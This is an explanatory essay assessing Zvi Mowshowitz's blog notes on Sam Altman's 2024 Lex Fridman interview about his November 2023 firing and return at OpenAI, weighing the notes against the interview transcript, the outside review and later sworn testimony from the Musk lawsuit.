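# Zvi Mowshowitz's Notes on Sam Altman's March 2024 Interview with Lex Fridman

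## The firing, the interview and the notes

On 18 March 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman released a two-hour interview with Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The first twenty or so minutes dealt with November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then, within five days, agreed to take him back. A week later Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer who follows AI closely, published *On Lex Fridman's Second Podcast with Altman* (2024), a blog post of timestamped notes on the interview. He summarised what Altman said and in many places drew conclusions about what Altman had done, wanted, or was choosing not to say. Whether those conclusions hold depends partly on facts about OpenAI that neither man explains.

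### A nonprofit in charge of a company

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ widely.

By 2019 the founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power, which a nonprofit could not easily raise. They created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit, whose board controlled it (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, set at 100 times the investment for the first round, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. All investors and employees signed an agreement that the company's duty to its founding charter came first, even if they lost their whole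 stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

So the directors did not answer to shareholders. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board. In the days after the firing, Fortune (2023) quoted one commentator who found it unusual that people supplying so much capital had no say in how it was used. OpenAI had designed its structure this way and had warned its investors about it.

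In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, Altman recalls that the board had also shrunk from nine members to six over about a year, and that the remaining directors could not agree on whom to add. Three of the six worked at OpenAI: Altman; Brockman, who was president and chairman of the board; and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Four votes were a majority on the board of six, but the earlier board of nine would have required five.

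OpenAI has since replaced this arrangement with a structure it announced in October 2025 and describes in *Our structure*. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business. The business is now a public benefit corporation whose investors hold ordinary shares with no cap on returns.

### Five days in November

Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023) reports that one of OpenAI's co-founders texted Altman on Thursday 16 November 2023, asking him to join a video call the next day. The same Thursday, the board approached Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, about taking his job. On Friday Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner fired him. In the announcement OpenAI (2023) posted that afternoon, they said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", meaning that he had not consistently told it what it needed to know to oversee the company. They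 gave no example there. Mowshowitz thought the few examples they offered over the next days were worse than silence, and employees complained that the board had never put any evidence in writing. The directors also named Murati interim chief executive that Friday and removed Brockman as chairman, expecting him to stay on as an employee. He quit within hours, and three senior researchers left with him.

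Altman says that by Saturday morning two of the directors had called to ask whether he would discuss coming back. Negotiations ran through the weekend. The press reported that they stalled over who would replace the directors and whether the outgoing ones would have to issue a statement clearing Altman of wrongdoing. On Sunday he came to the office on a visitor's pass, and Murati, whom the board had chosen to succeed him, was trying to rehire him. Late that night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, who became the second interim chief executive in three days. Shear told staff that he had checked the reasons for the firing before accepting, and that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety.

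A few hours later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. Sutskever then wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. He and Murati also signed a letter in which employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the whole board resigned. By Monday morning 505 of about 770 employees had signed it, and eventually 745 did.

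OpenAI announced late on Tuesday 21 November that it had reached an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a board of three, PBS (2023) reported the next morning. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, would chair the board. The other members would be Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Altman told Fridman that the outgoing directors had suggested Summers and that he had proposed Taylor before that weekend. Neither Altman nor Brockman got his board seat back. Altman and Taylor made the return formal in messages to staff on 29 November. They confirmed that Murati would go back to her old post and that Microsoft would send a non-voting observer to board meetings, and they promised an independent review of the events.

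### When Altman sat down with Fridman

The timing of the interview favoured Altman. On 8 March 2024, ten days before the interview's release, OpenAI announced that the law firm WilmerHale had finished the promised review. The review attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust and found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The board declared full confidence in him and restored him as a director. It also elected three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Altman told Fridman that more directors would follow.

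Altman was also being sued. Beaty and O'Brien (2024) reported at the start of March that Musk had sued him and OpenAI in a San Francisco court. Musk alleged that he had funded OpenAI because of an agreement to keep it a nonprofit working for the public, and that Altman and Brockman had broken that agreement. OpenAI's lawyers called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent" in a filing that Fortune (2024) covered six days before the interview came out. When Fridman asked about the case, Altman replied that he did not know what it was really about. Mowshowitz thought that was the right thing to say in public, and he gave the claims no chance on their legal merits. A chief executive who is being sued over his company's founding promises has good reason to be guarded about them, whatever he privately thinks of them, and the lawsuit alone may explain some of Altman's care with words.

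Musk withdrew the suit that June without giving a reason, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against ChatGPT-maker OpenAI without explanation*. He filed another in federal court two months later. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the court dismissed his claims in May 2026 after a jury found he had brought them too late. The second case produced sworn testimony about the firing, which neither Altman's listeners nor Mowshowitz had in March 2024.

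### What Mowshowitz already thought

Mowshowitz first became known as a professional player of the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. He belongs to the rationalist community, a loose network of writers and readers who took an early interest in the dangers of advanced AI. He publishes a long weekly digest of AI news on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. In *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the host credits him with having spent as much time tracking AI developments as anyone in the world. He works fast, and he warns subscribers on the blog's information page that corrections after posting are common.

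Mowshowitz published *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend* on the Monday of the board crisis. It mostly lists what he took to be established, with a few judgements. He wrote that the directors had "massively botched" the removal, whatever their reasons, and that Altman was "very good at power games". On the evidence available then, he saw "no villains", only people under great strain who had different information and different ideas of what would turn out well.

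Two days later, with the deal done, Mowshowitz took a firmer line, arguing that the crisis was a fight for control of OpenAI that Altman had started. His main evidence was Altman's response in October 2023 to an academic paper Toner had co-written, which compared OpenAI's safety efforts unfavourably with those of its rival Anthropic. Altman reprimanded her and told colleagues by email that any criticism from a director "carries a lot of weight". According to Mowshowitz, Altman then used the dispute to try to get her off the board, and would presumably have gone on to reshape the rest of it. Mowshowitz argued that the board's only real power was to hire and fire the chief executive, and that it would gradually lose that power if it didn't use it.

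Some parts of this argument have better support than others. The evidence for the reprimand was an email quoted in the New York Times. The evidence for the plan to remove Toner was vaguer. Mowshowitz quoted a passage from the newspaper reporting that senior leaders, including Sutskever, had discussed whether she should be removed. He acknowledged that he was presuming the wider design on the board. He also wrote that nobody outside yet knew what had motivated the directors.

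Readers disputed the argument in the comments. One asked why four directors out of six had to choose between firing Altman on the spot and surrendering to him. The commenter suggested they could have added allies to the board, taken away his board seat but left him in his job, or publicly demanded a plan for catching up with Anthropic on safety. Another replied that none of this would have stopped him from trying again, and that the majority of four was fragile anyway, since Sutskever changed sides within days. But Sutskever changed sides during a staff revolt that the firing had set off, so his reversal is poor evidence of what he would have done if the board had tried something milder.

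In the same post, Mowshowitz credited Altman with sincerely believing that his own way was best for everyone, and with understanding the dangers of AGI better than most. But he wrote that if Altman had wanted OpenAI to thrive without him, he could have made that happen, and had instead shown he was willing to destroy it. So Mowshowitz already had a theory of Altman's conduct when he came to the interview four months later, and the first entry in the notes applies it.

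### How the notes work

The notes are a numbered list of about fifty entries in the order of the conversation. Entries open with a timestamp and a paraphrase of that part of the interview, often followed by a judgement that isn't marked as separate. In the entry at 2:45, for example, Mowshowitz first reports Altman as saying that he had expected something crazy to happen at some point and that it had made OpenAI more resilient. This paraphrase is fair, though slightly more confident than the transcript, where Altman says he thinks the episode "helped us build up some resilience". Mowshowitz then adds his own opinion, which the transcript can't confirm or refute: "Yes from his perspective, but potentially very much the opposite from other perspectives."

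The verbs are the best guide to whether Mowshowitz is paraphrasing Altman or speaking for himself. "He notes" and "Altman says" introduce paraphrase, and where they are absent Mowshowitz is usually giving his own view. His quotations are not always exact. At 5:15 he quotes Altman as saying "his company nearly got destroyed", where the transcript has "My company very nearly got destroyed". The difference is unimportant there, but it is a reason to check the transcript when an inference depends on Altman's exact words.

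Only the first thirteen entries deal with the crisis and its aftermath. Much of the rest is about products and forecasts, such as the video generator Sora and the likely release date of GPT-5, and falls outside the subject here.

Mowshowitz thought Fridman had "overperformed", asking harder questions than Mowshowitz had expected and drawing out many answers that he believed were genuine. He thought the interview gave a sense of where Altman's head was, "or at least where he is presenting it as being", but that two hours with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have yielded more. No single revelation stood out to him, but he objected to Altman's phrase "theatrical risk" for the possibility that people lose the ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system. He called the phrase "strategically hostile" and said it made him sad, "whereas I was mostly happy with the rest of the interview".

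Mowshowitz never calls Altman evasive, but he does complain about particular answers. He remarks that Altman is choosing his words very carefully when he talks about Sutskever. After Altman describes the weekend, saying he was ready to move on and then came back, Mowshowitz writes, "I don't understand the story Altman is trying to tell here."

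## Did Altman risk AI safety to get his job back?

Altman's account of the day he was fired, in the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, puzzled Mowshowitz. Altman says the directors fired him on Friday afternoon and gave him few answers. He went through "a little period of confusion and rage" but quickly accepted the decision, since a board is entitled to make it. His job by then was running a fairly large company, but he had always liked working with researchers most, so he began planning "a very focused AGI research effort". By Friday night he was excited about it and discussing it with people. OpenAI's executives told him that evening that they were going to fight the board, but he says he still went to bed looking forward to the new project.

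On Saturday morning two directors, whom he doesn't name, called Altman. He recalls them saying that they hadn't meant to destabilise the company and asking to talk about his coming back. At first he didn't want to return, but after thinking about the staff, the partners and the shareholders, he decided he would if he got certain things. The main one, which he mentions earlier in the interview, was new board members. He didn't think he could work with the old board "in the same configuration".

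The talks dragged on while other companies tried to recruit OpenAI's staff. Every few hours Altman expected a deal that would let him return, but on Sunday evening the board appointed Shear. Altman calls that the low point and the only moment of the weekend when he felt anything like anger or hate. Two minutes earlier in the interview, however, he had mentioned the rage on Friday.

Mowshowitz's summary is slightly off. He writes that Altman "only flipped when he heard the executive team was going to fight back" and that the board then called. In the transcript, Altman changes his mind because of the directors' call, not the executives' plan. Mowshowitz also reports that Altman did not want to come back, but leaves out his second thoughts. The corrected sequence is that Altman accepted his dismissal, got an invitation to talk, hesitated, and then bargained. This still doesn't explain why he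 bargained for his own return when he could have helped someone else take over.

### The argument in the notes

Mowshowitz had given his answer in the first entry of the notes. It starts from a remark Altman makes in reply to Fridman's opening question, that at times he expected "it" to turn out "one of the worst things to ever happen for AI safety". Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. At times during the crisis, Altman thought it might be among the worst things ever to happen for AI safety.
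2. He could have come out strongly for Murati and a search for an outside chief executive or, after Sunday, asked everyone to accept Shear.
3. A handover of that kind would presumably have been fine for AI safety.
4. He did not support one.
5. So he was "willing to put that into play to keep power".

Mowshowitz calls Altman's remark a confession, but whether it is one depends on what Altman meant by "it". Just before the remark, Altman says that he had no idea what was happening and that it felt really bad. Just after it, he says he is happy that "it happened relatively early", since he had always expected something explosive before AGI. This last "it" must be the whole crisis, not his own campaign to return. If he thought the danger came from the firing and the collapse it threatened, he may have seen getting his job back as the way to reduce that danger. The remark would be a confession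 only if Altman believed that holding out made things worse or that standing aside would have made them safe, and he doesn't say he believed either.

Mowshowitz also thought that the research effort Altman was planning on Friday would have been "quite bad" for safety. By Mowshowitz's reasoning, leaving quietly was not enough, and Altman had to put his influence behind the people who had just fired him or whomever they chose. That is a lot to ask, though it might be expected of someone who really believed the stakes were so high.

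### Other explanations

Mowshowitz also posted the notes on LessWrong, the rationalist community's main forum, where one reader called this argument "kind of horrifying" but couldn't say quite why. A commenter offered four other explanations of Altman's behaviour. Altman might have thought that any change of chief executive would make OpenAI lose momentum, and that this would be bad for safety because OpenAI was more careful than its competitors. He might have doubted that OpenAI could find anyone else who understood the research, managed well and cared as much about safety as he did. He might have resented the directors who had just humiliated him and had no wish to make them look better. Or his fears might have been brief, so that he was already confident of winning whenever he escalated. The commenter thought it "a bit reckless/uncharitable" to rank Altman's priorities based on one remark.

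Altman was angrier than he let Fridman know, according to his testimony in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that he testified he was "still very angry" when he discussed returning and expected to have to "clean up a mess I didn't make". He told the jury he was so upset that he almost didn't come back. The anger could still have made him unwilling to help the directors' choice succeed, which is all the commenter suggested.

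Altman's texts with Mira Murati seem to weaken the idea that he was confident whenever he escalated. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 messages they exchanged over 14 hours, from early Sunday evening to Monday morning. At about 2:30 a.m., he asked her whether things were moving in a good or a bad direction, and she answered, "Directionally very bad." He also asked whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. So he was considering an escalation during a night when he could not have been sure of the outcome.

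In the interview, Altman warmly praises Murati for her work that weekend and her everyday decisions, and gives no hint that he would have worried about her running OpenAI. This counts against the explanation that he lacked a safe successor. The explanation about momentum fits his later testimony better. According to *Altman Fires Back At Musk During OpenAI Trial Testimony* (2026), he said that he came back out of concern for the mission and the staff, and that he didn't expect another chance to build a lab with OpenAI's mission and structure. He was then defending himself against the charge of betraying that mission, so he had a strong reason to put it this way.

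### Could someone else have taken over?

Mowshowitz wrote that a handover would "presumably" have been fine for safety, and the employees' letter is the obvious objection. Besides threatening to leave, the employees wrote that the way the directors had removed Altman and Brockman had "jeopardized all of this work". They also complained that the board had replaced Murati, the first to sign the letter, within two days, "against the best interests of the company".

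The letter is good evidence that Shear could not have run OpenAI against Altman's wishes, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened with Altman's help. The employees signed it while Altman was negotiating his return and Nadella was offering them jobs under him at Microsoft. Mowshowitz was asking what they would have done if Altman had instead told them to stay and work for Murati.

In *Thinking Machines' Murati on AI's Next Chapter* (2026), a June interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, Murati said she agreed to become interim chief executive and then realised that the board's decision was "potentially catastrophic for the company". Chang asked what would have happened if she had not done what she did. "I think quite likely OpenAI would have imploded," Murati replied. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage, changed this to a claim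 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not returned. Chang's question was about Murati's actions, which were largely an effort to bring Altman back, so the two claims are close. But Murati could have acted differently, for example by staying in the post and asking her colleagues to give the new arrangement a chance. She also told Chang that "there wasn't any transition plan". This may explain why the handover failed, but it doesn't show that every handover would have failed.

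Toner thought Murati could have made the difference. Field reports Toner's testimony that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and did not seem to understand that her own support would legitimise it. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati had helped bring about the firing before she turned against it, so it suits her to describe the turn as a rescue, and it suits Toner to put some of the blame for a failed plan on someone outside the board. But Murati is hardly a partisan of Altman's. She now runs a competing company, and The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* notes that she sidestepped the question when Chang asked whether people should trust him.

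Sutskever's evidence supports the same conclusion as Murati's. In an October 2025 deposition, he said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the firing, so at least one of the directors who voted for it had badly misjudged the staff. He later testified at trial that he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. This testimony carries some weight because he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He also had a large financial interest in OpenAI's survival, although he testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity that weekend. His stake was worth about $5 billion by November 2025, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

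Sutskever also said in his deposition that, on the Saturday or Sunday after the firing, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, siblings who had co-founded the company after leaving OpenAI. Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal, but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, especially Toner. He confirmed at the trial that the talks had taken place.

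These talks fit Murati's complaint that there was no plan, and they make Mowshowitz's alternative harder to picture. Within three days of the firing, the directors had appointed Murati, discussed handing the company to Anthropic, and hired Shear. Even if Altman had wanted to back the successor they chose, he would have had trouble knowing who that would be. A handover probably needed both his and Murati's support from the start, and by Sunday she was trying to rehire him.

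OpenAI's collapse might not have been bad for safety. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this was inconsistent with its mission. As he remembered it, Toner answered that it would be consistent, and put it even more directly than that. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but at that point his answer was "definitely" no. If Toner was right, a handover could have failed without making the world less safe. That would not much weaken Mowshowitz's charge, which concerns what Altman believed he was risking, and Altman plainly thought OpenAI's survival mattered.

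### What Altman offered and what he turned down

Altman never publicly backed a successor, but he privately raised the possibility of giving up. After Murati's bad news early on Monday, he asked what would make things better and told her he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps". He was less sure what to do if the directors were preparing lawsuits against him. He risked little by making the offer to Murati, who was working to bring him back, and walking away is not the same as asking the staff to stay. Still, the offer is some evidence against the view that he was determined to keep power no matter what.

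Another of Altman's messages is better evidence for Mowshowitz's suspicion than the remark he based it on. Altman told Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the directors to agree on a "configuration", and that he and Nadella had replied that it "doesn't work" and that they needed to start preparing a plan B. So Altman turned down at least one possible arrangement at a time when, by his own later account, he was watching the company being destroyed. The message shows that he held out for terms while the company was in danger, but not whether he did so because he wanted power or because he expected the same trouble again under a board he couldn't work with.

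### The explanation Altman did not give

Over an hour and a half into the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Altman comes close to answering the charge. He says that he didn't fight the board at first but clearly did later, and that he "can explain the nuance" and why he thinks it was okay. He doesn't explain it, and Fridman doesn't ask him to. Altman adds only that he can "completely defend the specifics" and that most people would agree. Mowshowitz's paraphrase, that Altman "defends his actions", is generous.

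The LessWrong commenter who had defended Altman against Mowshowitz's inference still found his account of the board's actions one-sided and underhanded, because he spoke as though everyone already agreed that the board had acted badly. The commenter objected that Altman dwelt on the support he had received and on the directors' inexperience, when the directors could have been inexperienced and still right about him. The commenter wanted Altman to say which of the directors' concerns were reasonable from their point of view, and to accept that the outside review had not settled the question of his character.

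The commenter had only skipped through the interview, and Altman does acknowledge at one point that people could comment on "how I should have done things differently", but he gives no example. Sutskever later supported Altman's point about inexperience, testifying that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". Sutskever had also believed that firing Altman was appropriate, so he held both of the views that the commenter thought Altman should have admitted were compatible.

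Altman's testimony in May 2026 may supply the missing explanation. According to the Daily Journal, he told the jury that he had accepted the decision and that "they asked me to come back the next morning". If the board itself wanted him back, he was hardly defying it by negotiating.

Other evidence supports only part of this. The directors do seem to have raised his return. In his texts to Murati, months before Musk first sued, Altman asked why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back", and she did not dispute this. But he told Fridman that two directors had asked whether they could talk about it, which is less than asking him to come back. Two directors were not a majority even of the four who had fired him. The same weekend, the directors were discussing a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. On Sunday the board announced that it "firmly stands by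 its decision", and it did not agree to reinstate him until Tuesday.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pressed Altman at the trial about his conditions for returning, which included removing the original board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval. The Saturday call can explain why Altman was negotiating, but not why he wanted those terms. He told Fridman he wanted them because he did not think he could work with the old board as it stood.

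## What Altman left out about why he was fired

The directors Altman didn't think he could work with had said publicly that they fired him because he "was not consistently candid" with them. Neither he nor Fridman mentions this reason in the part of the Lex Fridman Podcast interview about the crisis.

Fridman came close to the reasons for the firing when he asked how deep and rigorous the board's deliberations had been, or whether a few conversations had escalated into a firing. Altman answered that the directors were "well-meaning people on the whole" and that people under stress and time pressure make "suboptimal decisions". When Fridman asked what had been broken about the old board, Altman said that it had shrunk and that few of its members had much board experience.

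Nothing that came out later shows that these answers were false. Sutskever testified that the board was inexperienced and had rushed, and the outside review also found that the board had rushed. But Altman explained only why directors might decide badly, and left out what the decision was about.

At the 2026 trial, Altman testified that on the Friday he was fired, the board offered little justification beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming (Quartz, 2026). In the interview, then, he left out almost the only reason the board had given him. OpenAI had published that reason the day it fired him, so he can't have hoped to hide it, but a listener who didn't already know it could easily have concluded that inexperienced board members had panicked.

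Altman had said more in public only days before. On the day OpenAI announced the review's results, he wrote on Twitter that he had believed a former director was harming OpenAI, and he apologised, saying he "should have handled that situation with more grace and care". Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: The Board Expands* (2024), published on 12 March, took the director to be Toner and called the apology "more candor than we had right to expect", though not full candour. Altman and Fridman discuss the newly announced directors, so they must have recorded the interview after the announcement. In it, Altman said only that one could comment on how he should have done things differently.

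Mowshowitz doesn't object to any of this in his notes. He even takes Altman's emphasis on directors' track records as a sign of how weak the old board had been. He does point out that many details of November are still missing, but only much later, when Altman says OpenAI is bad at keeping secrets. His lack of objection is odd, because less than two weeks earlier he had written that he still believed Altman had lied to directors about one another's views.

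### "What did Ilya see?"

Sutskever had said almost nothing in public since the crisis, and people online joked that he must have seen something terrifying. Fridman brought up the joke, asking "What did Ilya see?" and suggesting that perhaps he had seen AGI and it had worried him. Altman replied that nobody at OpenAI had seen or built AGI. He added that he loved how seriously Sutskever took safety, including AI's effects on society, and that they had talked a lot over the past couple of years about how to get it right. When Fridman asked why Sutskever had been so quiet, Altman said he didn't want to speak for him and that Fridman should ask him.

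Altman praised Sutskever's character but didn't say what Sutskever had held against him. This omission came between two answers that were not misleading. It was reasonable for him to decline to explain a colleague's silence, and his denial about AGI was direct and hasn't been contradicted by later evidence.

Mowshowitz instead wrote that the "clear implication" was that whatever Sutskever saw had made him "concerned from a safety perspective". But Fridman, not Altman, raised the worry. Altman described Sutskever's long-standing habit of mind, and people can admire a colleague's caution without hinting that a discovery alarmed him.

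The inference also fits badly with what Mowshowitz believed about the firing. In *The Board Expands* he repeated his earlier view that it had not been about safety. A year after the notes, in *OpenAI #12* (2025), he called the safety explanation "a false narrative largely spread by Altman's allies". In the notes, he may have meant only that Altman was implying a safety scare, not that there had been one. If so, Altman was encouraging listeners to believe a story that Mowshowitz thought untrue, which would have been a more serious complaint than the one he made.

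### The outside review

Altman could have answered the charge about his candour by pointing to the outside review by WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published, the old board fired Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. The board did so without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond. WilmerHale found that the board had the right to fire him but did not have to.

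This doesn't clear him. A board can reasonably keep a chief executive who has sometimes been less than candid, and the summary doesn't say whether Altman had been. WilmerHale did conclude that the directors' announcement had "accurately recounted" their reasons. That supports the view that they really fired him over his candour, but it doesn't show that they were right about it. Mowshowitz's claim in *The Board Expands* that the review had found "no wrongdoing anywhere" goes further than the summary.

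Mowshowitz meant it sarcastically, since he thought the investigation "probably was not real". His main evidence was a Washington Post report in which someone WilmerHale had interviewed said the firm offered no way to share information confidentially. He also quoted the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who had heard the same thing and that the review covered only the firing. OpenAI's summary describes a somewhat wider review, including issues WilmerHale identified itself. The claims about confidentiality come from unnamed people, but they matter if true, because employees would have been criticising a chief executive who was already back in charge.

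Outsiders can't settle this from the published record. OpenAI released only the summary, which mentions several briefings to the board committee overseeing the review but no written report. In a statement responding to the summary, Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", but they gave no examples.

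### The accusations become specific

The day before OpenAI announced the review's results, the New York Times reported that Murati and Sutskever had each complained to directors about Altman in October 2023. Murati told her staff that she had never gone to the board, and that when individual directors asked her for feedback, she told them only what she had already told Altman. Sutskever's lawyer also denied that Sutskever had approached the board. This was roughly what the public knew when Mowshowitz wrote the notes.

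Toner, who was not under oath, gave examples on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board and in some cases lied to it. According to her, the directors learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, and Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund.

In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal published an excerpt from a book by its reporter Keach Hagey, who had spoken to insiders. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the excerpt, describes several episodes. In the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. He also did not tell the board about a trial of GPT-4 that Microsoft ran in India before the committee had approved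 it. Altman said he did not benefit from owning the Startup Fund, which held $175 million.

Mowshowitz thought another episode in Hagey's account was enough on its own to require firing Altman. Altman had reportedly told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board over her academic paper, when McCauley had said no such thing. Mowshowitz had long suspected something close to this, and he wrote in *OpenAI #12* that Hagey had confirmed his story.

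Sutskever's deposition later complicated this account a little, because he too had considered removing Toner. He testified that publishing the paper while she was a director had seemed to him "not far from obviously inappropriate", that he had discussed with Altman whether she should leave, and that at one point he had supported her leaving. A false report about McCauley would still be serious.

In *OpenAI #12* Mowshowitz wrote that there were "only two choices": either the board had a duty to fire Altman, or the directors were "outright lying about what happened". He also pasted Hagey's article into the chatbot Claude and got the answer that the firing appeared justified. A reader objected that a prompt like his would probably get a yes whether or not the article supported that conclusion. The larger problem is that Mowshowitz left out the possibility that the directors could have honestly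 believed reports that were wrong or incomplete.

### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever showed in his October 2025 deposition how much the directors had relied on reports like these. He had written them a 52-page memo, probably at D'Angelo's request. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. He thought the right response was to fire Altman. He sent the memo to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He didn't send it to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear".

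Much of what Sutskever had seen was screenshots, and he recalled that most or all of them had come from Murati. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked him what he had done to check Murati's information. The memo said that the start-up investor Y Combinator, which Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever got this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it.

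In another passage, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of GPT-4, needed a safety review. Sutskever had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the OpenAI lawyer whose opinion was in dispute. He didn't know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. "But back then, I thought I knew it." He told Eddy that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", though he had learned no facts that changed his view.

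Some of the complaints weren't about honesty, and one was about indecision. In testimony that Mowshowitz quoted in November 2025, Sutskever said he had faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Dario Amodei's conditions, which were to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. The memo is strong evidence of why Sutskever wanted Altman gone, but much weaker evidence that each episode happened as he described.

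Mowshowitz thought the deposition settled why Altman was fired. He wrote that the firing "really was primarily a lying and management problem" and "mostly not a fight over AI safety". He quoted the memo's opening accusation but not the exchanges in which Sutskever admitted that he hadn't checked. He also quoted a defence of Altman by Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who expected the record to show that Altman was "no more flawed than anyone, more virtuous than most". Mowshowitz thought this was clearly wrong, but said he would not want to swap Altman for a generic replacement. He also noted that Toner disputed Sutskever's account of the merger talks with Anthropic, which is another reason not to rely on Sutskever's word alone.

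In an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described memos by Sutskever, Amodei and others as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that people close to Altman had privately doubted whether he could be trusted to run OpenAI. Amodei had left OpenAI years before the crisis, so his complaints probably don't depend on Murati's screenshots, but he runs one of OpenAI's main competitors.

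### What the witnesses said at trial

Murati's testimony was stronger evidence against Altman than Sutskever's memo, because she was describing conversations she had taken part in. In a recorded deposition played in court on 6 May 2026, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth. When asked whether he had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she said, "Not always."

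Unlike Sutskever, Murati had checked with Kwon. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) quotes her as saying that what Altman and Kwon were telling her "were not the same thing". The mismatch could have come from a misunderstanding, but Hagey had reported that the company's top lawyer denied giving the advice. Murati also had less reason than the directors to justify the firing. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller explanation, even though she thought he told different people opposite things.

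Murati was an executive, however, and the directors had accused Altman of a lack of candour with the board, so their own testimony is more direct evidence. According to Ortutay and O'Brien, Toner said in a recorded deposition that there had been "no one single cause" and described a "pattern of behavior" related to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". She traced the decision to Sutskever contacting her with concerns, which is hard to reconcile with his lawyer's denial in 2024.

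McCauley also testified. Piedmont Exedra reports that when Musk's lawyer, Molo, cross-examined Altman, he listed her with Sutskever, Murati and Toner as witnesses who had sworn that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. This was an opposing lawyer's summary of their testimony. According to DW, Molo also cited a former director's testimony about a "toxic culture of lying".

Shivon Zilis, another former director, supported one of Toner's examples. According to the Khaleej Times, she testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". She works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness. But Altman's account could be true even if the directors didn't know about ChatGPT in advance.

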